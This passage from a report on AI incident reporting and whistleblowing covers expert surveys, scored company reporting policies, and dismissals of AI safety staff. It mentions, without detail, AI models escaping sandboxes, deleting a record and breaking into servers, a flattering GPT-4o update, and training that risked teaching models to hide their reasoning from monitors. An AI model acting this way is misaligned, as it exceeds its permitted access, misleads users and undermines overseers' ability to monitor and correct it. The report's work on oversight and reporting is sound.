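Uuk and colleagues drew on that suggestion and included whistleblower protection among their 27 measures. They described it as clear reporting processes, assurances against retaliation and an end to restrictive non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company. Between 66 and 75 percent of the experts thought it would be effective, depending on the risk. The range is narrower than for incident reporting, perhaps because insiders can reveal almost any kind of problem, including those that haven't caused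 an incident. In the trial survey, whistleblower protection was among the five highest-rated measures.

Many commenters wanted the law to require such protections rather than rely on voluntary promises. Some doubted that protections work in practice, since whistleblowers in other fields have suffered retaliation despite them. Others raised concerns about trade secrets and possible abuse, and one wanted the protections to cover contractors and outside evaluators as well as employees. Experts were told to assume that the protections worked, so these comments matter more than the percentages for anyone drafting a policy.

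### What machine-learning researchers thought in 2019

An older survey reached researchers who were not specialists in governance. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17 percent) answered at least some questions. The funders included Open Philanthropy and a research programme of the US Defense Department. The survey ran in September and October 2019, so the results are dated, but they show what these researchers thought before large language models made AI a public issue.

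The survey covered research findings, not incidents. In it, 59 percent agreed that research institutions, including companies, should seriously discuss the ethical implications of potentially harmful work before publishing it, but only 20 percent agreed strongly. The idea was topical because OpenAI had recently held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for months, citing the danger of misuse. In the 2023 survey, 50 of 51 experts (98 percent) supported a similar statement on internal review before publication. The difference could come from the choice of people, the wording or the four years between the surveys, and the available data are not enough to separate these causes. Still, it suggests that a hand-picked group of governance experts is a poor guide to the views of the wider field.

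In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 84 percent of researchers said authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. A survey on incidents could likewise ask separately whether developers should disclose that an incident occurred, what caused it, and the technical details that might help someone repeat it.

Trust in institutions is relevant to who should receive reports. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, while US-based researchers gave the US military only 0.73. Trusting a body to shape AI is different from trusting it with an incident report, and opinions may have changed since.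 But the results are a reason to be careful with phrases like "appropriate state actors", because a researcher who would gladly send a report to a civilian safety institute might not send it to a defence ministry.

Zhang and colleagues also asked people who objected to certain military projects what they would do if their organisation took one on. For lethal autonomous weapons, 31 percent of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out in the media or online. These answers concern a hypothetical case, and many people would find it harder to follow through with their job at stake.

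### What people who track incidents want

The most recent evidence comes from people who would use incident reports. For *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, researchers spent January to April 2026 consulting 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, 31 by video and 11 in writing. They then surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultation, for a total of 57 participants.

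Many of the people consulted relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches to learn about incidents. Compliance teams in finance passed news links around informally. Apart from the methods the researchers were proposing, people most often requested access to more incident data and ways to filter it. An adviser on EU policy wanted a central source showing how risks were changing, which could inform updates to the EU's code of practice for AI models.

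The project aims to estimate whether particular kinds of harm are becoming more frequent or severe. About 90 percent of the questionnaire's respondents rated its aims as "needed" or "greatly needed", and 95 percent said they would use its results if they could trust them. But the researchers were measuring demand for their own method, and people who agree to discuss incident monitoring probably value it more than most. Respondents did not say what developers should be obliged to disclose. Only one participant in either exercise worked in the technology sector, so the results hardly reflect the views of the companies that would supply the data.

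Large expert studies also include few people from frontier AI companies. In the Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, only nine of the 272 experts said they worked at one. People outside these companies are well placed to say what information they lack, but they know less about what a developer can find out in the first hours after an incident, or what that would take.

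### Whom to tell, how fast and how publicly

The surveys do not settle these questions, so most of the detail comes from written proposals. These proposals explain their authors' reasoning but do not measure how many experts share it.

To speed up reporting, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies and a government agency each name a contact person, with a 24-hour telephone line for emergencies. Companies would also fill in a short form describing the incident, its effects and the steps they have taken. The proposal follows the example of nuclear power, where US plants must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. The paper acknowledges that many incidents, including near misses, need no immediate action to contain them. California's law also sets deadlines by urgency, requiring reports within 24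 hours for an imminent danger of death or serious injury and within 15 days for other critical safety incidents.

A report filed quickly can't be complete. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a company may struggle at first to say how many users an incident harmed or whether it can repair the damage, and that these questions may fit better in a later submission. They leave open how much an initial report should say about causes. In the engineer's case, the company could report within a day that a model had entered a server outside its sandbox and deleted the record. Explaining why might take months. If the law required that explanation in the initial report, the company would have to guess or file late.

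*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that developers give different levels of detail to different readers. Publishing some of what outsiders would want to know about the models a company uses internally could weaken its security, expose its intellectual property or damage its reputation. Developers could give the fuller account confidentially to a regulator or to independent evaluators such as METR. Security is a strong reason for confidentiality, but reputation is a weak one, because the reports the public most needs to see may be the embarrassing ones. The paper leaves it to later work to specify which facts should be public and which should go only to regulators.

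Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the Frontier Model Forum members that have already agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. Members may be exchanging valuable warnings, but outsiders cannot check, which is a drawback of relying on "other labs" as the recipient of disclosures.

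Even broad agreement on reporting may not settle whether a company must report a particular event. Most of the experts surveyed in 2023 would surely have called the attack on Hugging Face an accident worth reporting, but LawAI considered it "far from clear" that the attack triggered the reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois. The unsolved problems listed by The Future Society (2026), an AI governance non-profit, include how to give companies an effective incentive to disclose incidents and whether incident management should be precautionary or only reactive.

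### Agreement is not a measured effect

The experts in these surveys predicted that AI incident reporting would reduce harm, but none had observed a reporting system doing so. Uuk and colleagues told the experts they surveyed to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. This was a reasonable way to compare the measures on their merits, but those assumptions are the ones most likely to prove wrong. Bommasani and colleagues noted that compliance with mandatory reporting has often been low in other fields.

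Under the survey's instructions, experts should judge a measure as if it were well run. An expert might believe that a well-run reporting system would cut a certain harm by 40 percent but see only a one-in-four chance that it would be well run. If a badly run system achieves nothing, she expects a reduction of 10 percent, but she should still answer based on the 40 percent. The answers also don't show how large an effect experts expected, because one who expected a slight improvement and one who expected a dramatic one could both agree that the measure would be effective. Uuk and colleagues warn that the survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures. They add that an expert who agreed that a measure would be effective does not necessarily want it adopted, since the survey did not cover costs.

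The researchers also selected the measures partly because experts had recommended them before and because they could plausibly reduce risk, so it would have been surprising if other experts had found most of them useless.

The surveys are also not fully independent of each other. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote all three of the surveys by Schuett, Zhang and Uuk and their colleagues. Judging by the published lists of names, at least three people answered both the 2023 and the 2024 survey. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, who later proposed a design for incident reporting, took part in the 2024 survey, and Heim had co-written the 2023 one. This overlap is normal in a small field and no sign of bad faith, but it means that similar answers across the surveys are weaker confirmation than they would be from separate groups.

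Measuring the effect would be hard even with a reporting system in place, because the system itself would change how many incidents staff report. Suppose models at one company escape their sandboxes 100 times a year, and staff report 10 of the escapes. If a new rule made everyone more careful and also persuaded staff to report more often, reports could triple to 30 even though escapes fell by half to 50.

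Incident counts can also rise because systems are used more. US regulators recorded 537 crashes involving self-driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. But the estimated distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from roughly 9 to 5.5. Developers would therefore need to disclose how much their systems are used, along with what went wrong, for people to interpret their incident figures correctly.

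Uuk and colleagues call for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes. Researchers could start with a narrower question than total harm, such as whether one company's report leads another to find the same fault. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and their staff could say whether they looked because of OpenAI's report. If they did, that would be direct evidence that disclosure helps other developers find problems.

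## What companies say about their own reporting channels and disclosures

Companies describe their reporting channels in published policies and in answers to outside questionnaires. These sources show what a company has promised, but not whether its employees know about the promise or trust it, and many of the insiders AIWI heard from did not.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the fullest set of company answers. It was published in July and covers evidence up to 3 June. The institute sent nine AI companies a questionnaire in April. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing, including who may report, what they may report and to whom, and how the company protects people who report.

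### Who answered

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the questionnaire. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did not. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only one of five American companies not to respond, which means xAI had responded at that time.

Three of the five companies gave new answers about whistleblowing. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the section, writing that nothing had changed since the previous year. Google DeepMind had given detailed answers in late 2025, but Z.ai had declined to answer the section in both 2025 editions, so its "no changes" doesn't show how it handles whistleblowing.

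Companies have some reason to answer the questionnaire, and to answer favourably. Returning it is one of the 37 indicators used to grade them, and the institute gives zero points for any feature of a whistleblowing policy it has no information about. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

xAI's earlier answers show how little an unverified answer may be worth. In the summer of 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that management had to approve any investigation of a whistleblower's report, and that its policy did not provide for anonymous reports. A few months later it gave the opposite answer to both questions. Over the same period, the concerns its policy covered shrank from four types to one, violations of the law. xAI may have rewritten its policy, or a different person may have filled in the form. Outsiders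 can't tell, because xAI has not published the policy.

### Who can report, to whom and about what

The table compares the four companies that have answered in detail. Google's answers date from late 2025, and the others from 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects former employees from retaliation | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits for former staff and contractors | Some channels, such as HR, are for current staff only | None | No answer | Fewer channels for both groups |
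| Covers misleading statements to regulators or the public | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlines | Confirms receipt in 7 days, gives an update in 30 | No answer | No answer | Same as OpenAI, plus an outcome in 90 days |
| Has agreements that could deter people from disclosing risks | Yes, but they limit only public disclosure | No | No answer | Yes, but they limit only public disclosure |

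All four companies said their policies cover credible safety concerns even if nobody has broken a specific rule. As described, these policies would cover the engineer whose model left its sandbox and deleted the record. All four also said the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without asking for approval.

OpenAI employees might be less well protected after they leave the company. The latest edition of OpenAI's list of protected people adds research partners, suppliers and anyone who helps a whistleblower, but it still leaves out former employees. This may be an oversight, since OpenAI describes the limits on former staff as a practical matter of which channels they can reach. It still matters, because former employees can speak more freely than current ones, and some own company shares that they could fear losing.

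OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said that reports can go to a board member, a compliance or risk officer, the legal department, human resources, an outside third party or directly to an authority. Meta is developing a separate procedure for reporting breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic risks. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and every report will ultimately reach an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These recipients should be able to understand the reports, but an employee who thinks a release is being rushed might not want her report to reach the executive in charge of AI. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta zero points on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

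In the questionnaire, OpenAI and Anthropic both chose "Full", the strongest option, for whether they protect employees who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. But OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce laws or regulations, which would not include a newspaper. The institute gave OpenAI's policy 5 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, and Anthropic's policy zero.

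The questionnaire also listed seven forms of retaliation, including two less visible ones that employees fear, exclusion from meetings and blacklisting within the industry. Anthropic said its policy explicitly prohibits all seven. OpenAI replied that its policy prohibits retaliation generally and that the law already defines the term broadly. Its reply mentions dismissal, demotion, poor reviews, pay cuts and harassment, but not exclusion from meetings or blacklisting. OpenAI had ticked both in the summer of 2025, so it probably still regards them as retaliation. Even so, an employee could more easily rely on a policy that names the specific form of retaliation she experienced.

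### Which policies the public can read

In November 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index with a public whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it planned to share more soon. By June 2026, Anthropic had also published a policy, but the other seven companies had not.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, four months after current and former employees publicly demanded stronger rights to warn about risks. In late 2025, OpenAI said it promised no deadlines for handling reports. It updated the policy in January 2026, and it now promises to confirm receipt within 7 days and give an update within 30. California's new law, which requires monthly updates for some reports, may explain the change.

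Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic keeps internal a second, broader policy that covers violations of the law and of other company rules. The engineer's finding might not breach the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which case outsiders could not read the rules that would protect her.

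The published policy is unusual in letting employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking commits an employee to less than filing a formal report does, and it could help people who aren't sure that what they saw is serious, a doubt that about half of AIWI's respondents shared.

Google and the Future of Life Institute disagree about whether Google has a public whistleblowing policy. In late 2025, Google told the institute that its code of conduct was one, and that it also had several internal policies on whistleblowing. The institute did not accept the code as a public policy, though its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune soon afterwards that Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy was an example of progress. Both positions are defensible, since the code tells employees where to take a concern and forbids retaliation, but most of the details that the institute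 scored came from Google's private answers.

Meta likewise summarises its internal policy in a public code of conduct. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy. Alibaba's code of ethics mentions whistleblower procedures but does not describe them. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

AIWI has campaigned for all of these companies to publish their internal reporting policies. It argues that most employees try internal channels first, so these channels have to work, and that outsiders can't judge the policies without reading them. It also wants companies to release figures on how their channels perform. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing statistics, according to the Future of Life Institute.

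One company responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published a policy during the campaign. The campaign may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic also had to prepare for new state whistleblowing laws. No company in the index has published figures on how well its channels work.

A company can publish an excellent policy and still punish people who use it, and employees can already read their own company's rules if they know where to look. The main benefit of publication is that lawyers, journalists and job applicants can find gaps that employees might miss, such as the absence of former employees from OpenAI's list.

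### How the institute scored the policies

The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 features in five groups, then averaged the five group scores to get an overall score. Most of the features come from an international standard (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and the institute added others about AI. AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish these policies, supported the research.

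| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| **Overall** | **5.7** | **5.6** | **5.4** | **4.7** |

xAI scored 1.0, based on its 2025 answers. Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. A zero means only that the institute found no information, so these companies could have better policies than their scores suggest.

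The order of the top three companies means little. Google's four scores for AI-specific provisions are all 10, yet the institute gives those provisions a combined score of 9. A 10 would raise Google's overall score to 5.8 and put it first. The scores also don't always match the answers. Google claimed the strongest deadlines of any company, including a right to go to regulators if it missed them, but received 0 for confirming receipt within a week and 2 for giving feedback within three months. OpenAI promised less and received 10 for both, perhaps because its promise is in a published policy that anyone can read.

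None of the nine companies scored any points for watching for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation ends, when a whistleblower might quietly lose good assignments. None scored for measuring whether its system works, for instance by tracking how satisfied people were after reporting. None had an outside body certify its system. Only Google scored any points for letting people appeal an investigation's outcome. The companies have documented more about how to submit a report than about what happens to the report and its author afterwards.

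### How outsiders judge a speak-up culture

A separate indicator in the index covers whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear. It draws on past whistleblowing cases, leaks, resignations over safety, the use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, how leaders respond to dissent, and outside evidence on how safe staff feel. Evidence from the last two years is supposed to count twice as much as older evidence, which rewards companies that have reformed.

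The institute says a good company would have no credible retaliation case in the last 24 months, and at least 70 percent of its staff would agree in an anonymous survey that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The index lists no such survey for any of the nine companies. If a company published one, readers would need its response rate to interpret the result.

A panel of outside experts gave each company one grade for governance and accountability, which covered its culture, its legal structure, and the openness and quality of its whistleblowing policy. Panel members decided how much weight to give each part. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−. The other four failed. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their policies, and were harshest about Meta, which was enforcing a non-disparagement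 agreement against a former employee.

They disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some saw too little evidence to judge, while others noted that nobody has publicly reported retaliation at these companies. The lack of reports is weak evidence of a good culture, because there would also be none at a company where everyone was too frightened to speak.

The panel also graded companies' published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks, using criteria from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates such frameworks. Culture is only a small part of the criteria. It falls under risk governance, one of four indicators, which also covers clear responsibility for risks, independent oversight and openness about incidents. Anthropic's framework received the highest grade, a B−, but the grade doesn't show what the reviewers thought of the framework's provisions on speaking up.

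### What companies disclose about incidents

The index also examines whether companies have committed to telling governments, other developers or the public about serious incidents, and what they have disclosed so far. Anthropic has the most detailed written procedure, which calls for an incident commander to assemble a response team and for reports to authorities within the legal deadlines. Google says it "aims" to inform governments if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk that Google has not reduced. Meta promises to give authorities summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, "as appropriate", and says it will update a model's public safety report after a major incident. The institute found no commitments from xAI or Mistral. For the three Chinese companies, it cites only national rules, which mainly concern unlawful content.

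OpenAI's entry reads "No policy" because it has no written policy that meets the question's full terms. The policy would have to require the company to notify authorities when tests show that a model exceeds its own limit for unacceptable risk, even if the company will never release the model. This is a gap, because such a model could be dangerous inside the company. OpenAI did describe other processes for handling incidents in the same questionnaire, including response plans, on-call staff and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide, which it had used in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

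Most of the public incident reports in the index describe misuse by outsiders. OpenAI published nine of these between February 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic three in 2025 and Google one. They cover hackers, scammers and covert influence campaigns, and are useful to people who defend against them. They are also comfortable for a company to publish, because they show it catching the offender. The engineer's finding would be harder to publish because it concerns the company's own model and poorly secured sandbox.

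The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information under their private agreement, but it did not say which companies had shared what.

### An accidental fault in training

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded models' "chain of thought" during training. This is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI tries to avoid grading it because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its real plans.

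In a one-sentence summary for the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that the accidental grading was limited and affected some models that were already public, that it had corrected the training process, and that it had found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. The summary links to a longer post but omits which models were affected, how long the fault lasted, and whether an employee or an automated check discovered it. The finding of no clear evidence also depends on the quality of the tests, because a weak test might miss a model that had learned to hide a little of its reasoning.

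The disclosure was still valuable because other developers could check their own training for the same mistake. Nobody outside OpenAI had reported any harm. In Wei and Heim's terms the mistake was a hazard, which many definitions of a reportable incident would leave out. The questionnaire also asked companies whether developers should disclose when their training puts pressure on a model's reasoning. OpenAI did not tick that principle, although it had just made such a disclosure.

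In the questionnaire, Google selected the answer that it had changed its latest model between safety testing and release and had described all the changes in the model's documentation. But in its explanation, Google said that the summary published with the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not mention "very minor" adjustments made after testing. Google added that its full safety reports give more detail, and that it had last published one for the previous version, Gemini 3.0 Pro. The adjustments may well have been harmless, but readers of the published summary had no way to know that the tests were on a slightly different model.

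## What happened to people who reported or spoke out

One way to check whether the fears AI professionals report in surveys are realistic is to look at documented cases of people who reported a danger or spoke out. However, the best collection of cases comes from other industries, and most of the well-documented AI cases involve a single company, OpenAI.

### Thirty cases from other industries

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, published by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker in March 2026, examines a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The lists came from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Each case took 90 minutes to three hours to research, mainly from interviews and newspaper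 reports.

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation of some kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment, including hostility at work | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |
| The career changed little or not at all | 23–40% |
| The career benefited | 17–30% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

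The figures are ranges because some cases lacked information. Seventeen cases had clear evidence of retaliation and three more had too little to decide, so the true count is between 17 and 20. Harassment was somewhat more common than dismissal, which fits the AI employee's prediction to AIWI that the consequences would be subtle.

Beri and Baker also recorded what had discouraged these people before they reported. At least 43 percent of cases involved fear of retaliation, and at least 40 percent involved doubt that anyone would act on the report. Surveys of AI staff have hardly measured this doubt.

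Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation and half to someone outside it, but at least 83 percent made their last report to someone outside. The study describes whistleblowing as a long process, often with several failed attempts, in which people turn to increasingly independent recipients. Part of this pattern comes from how the cases were chosen. An employee whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to contact a journalist and will probably never appear on a list of notable whistleblowers.

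### Why famous cases may not be typical

The same selection could inflate the retaliation figure, because retaliation makes a case more newsworthy. If employers retaliated against 20 of every 100 whistleblowers, and cases with retaliation were six times as likely to become famous as cases without it, 60 percent of famous cases would involve retaliation (20 × 6 = 120, against 80 × 1 = 80). That is about what the study found.

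Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, overrepresents famous people and includes only successful reports. They attribute the low rate of anonymity largely to this bias, since a named person makes a better news story. AIWI's 30 anonymous cases from a single year suggest they are right, at least for AI.

Beri and Baker argue that their other findings are more reliable, because two of them match studies that did not rely on famous cases. Earlier research also found that whistleblowers move towards reporting to people outside their organization. A study of whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry found that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, which agrees with the moral motives Beri and Baker saw in at least 87 percent of their cases. Because journalists and whistleblowers both have reasons to make motives look noble, Beri and Baker compared several accounts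 of each case before assigning a motive.

This is a fair defence of the findings about recipients and motives. It is weaker support for the retaliation figure, because neither comparison tests how often employers retaliate. The study is good evidence that retaliation is common among whistleblowers whose cases become well known, but the rate among all employees who report a problem could be much lower.

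### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate for whistleblowers. News reporting supports the main point. A Bloomberg story published in The Financial Gazette, *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, says that employees had complained about agreements tied to their shares, and that OpenAI, after some pushback, said it would release past employees from them.

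OpenAI's agreement put pressure on Kokotajlo before he had said anything in public, so it was not a punishment for a report. It would have put the same pressure on a departing colleague who had nothing to report. Most people who sign such an agreement leave no record of what they might have said, so counting cases of retaliation can't measure its effect.

Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. His account of the research culture is one person's view, but OpenAI confirmed that the agreements existed when it released people from them.

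### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risks from conduct that was still legal. The letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to provide a way to report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to promise not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

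According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed out that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. The letter may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy that October, but the company faced several other pressures at the time.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering few details. The criticism is reasonable, because readers could not judge how serious the unnamed risks were. But people who believe a contract forbids them to share details can hardly use those details to support their claims. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed, credited the company with changing its non-disparagement policy and added that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

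Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, says he sent the board a memo after a major security incident, arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its models from spies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports his claim that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo, and that the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty before dismissing him. OpenAI has denied that it dismissed him over his security concerns. If he was warned for sharing the memo, that matters whatever the reason for his dismissal, because a board can't oversee a company whose staff get into trouble for writing to it.

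### The executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues, who cite The Wall Street Journal, present the dismissal as part of a pattern. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and that it dismissed her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she flatly denies.

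The timing looks suspicious but proves little, because objecting to launches is part of a safety executive's job. If she raised an objection every month, a dismissal for any reason would have come within weeks of one. A company that wanted to punish her for objecting could also use this to explain away the timing. To judge whether the dismissal was retaliation, an outsider would need to see the complaint against her and know when it was made and how OpenAI had treated other executives who faced similar complaints.

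She raised her concerns inside the company, as internal policies ask employees to do. Even if OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was genuine, her colleagues saw her object and then lose her job, and they could judge the reason no better than anyone else.

### Open dissent in the summer of 2026

The July letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development was much safer to sign. No company is known to have punished anyone for signing it. The signatories included vice presidents at Meta and Google, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, which would have made it awkward for the company to punish employees who did.

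The letter had little immediate effect on US law. In September, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) wrote in *'Gambling with our lives'* that regulation still seemed far off and that the White House preferred a voluntary framework. Later that month OpenAI signed a White House accord. Its commitments included working with an independent auditor or evaluator, and President Trump called them "morally binding". The accord followed both the letter and the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to say how much the signatories achieved.

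Two people spoke out as they left their companies. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic said it had "always been transparent" about unprecedented risks and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. It did not dispute the danger.

David Robinson left OpenAI after working on safety there for three and a half years, and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. NewsRadio 1040 WHO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) summarises his argument that repeated failures of safety controls are common across the industry, and that AI companies need standards as strict as those for nuclear power plants. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and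 had paused training its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

That reply is about models, while Robinson's complaint was about culture, so both statements could be true. Neither Coxon nor Robinson appears to have suffered retaliation. But both had already given up their jobs, so they could not be fired, which is the most obvious way for an employer to punish someone. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to someone who made the same criticism and wanted to stay.

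### The three dismissals of autumn 2026

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and each gave a separate account on X. The table draws on Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

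| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the company gave, according to the employee | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined the Hugging Face attack | The way Korbak communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Investigated the attack; worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Never shared the company's intellectual property |
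| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | Had access for earlier recruiting work, and IT had not removed it on request |

Korbak said OpenAI put nothing in writing. OpenAI's public statements give no details of any violation, but they contradict the researchers' account. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and let safety staff talk openly with researchers elsewhere.

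More details came out later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

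The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people who simply value privacy also use them. Because the messages disappear, neither side has a full record, so OpenAI may be unable to prove a leak and the researchers may be unable to disprove one.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came after an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which would worry any company. Both sides may also be partly right. If OpenAI's information rules are so broad that many employees break them, the company could dismiss safety staff for real violations that it would overlook in others. The best test would be to compare these dismissals with how OpenAI has treated similar violations by employees outside safety, but it has not published that information.

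It isn't clear that the three were whistleblowers. Korbak and Balesni say they talked to outside groups as part of their jobs, and none of the three says that a particular report led to the dismissals. They deny being the source of a September article in The Information about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

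Advocates for whistleblowers were less cautious. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) points out that OpenAI dismissed the three employees two days after signing the White House accord on outside evaluation. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI but weak evidence of its motive, since the company had probably begun its investigation before it signed. The article also reports Wang's claim that she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. If her account is true and OpenAI dismissed her for this, other employees have a reason to hide their own mistakes, and an incident reporting system needs them to disclose those mistakes.

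The researchers wrote that the dismissals and how OpenAI talked about them had made colleagues "afraid to speak". That is plausible, but the researchers had left the company by then, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff from before and after the dismissals.

### Two warnings before the Hugging Face attack

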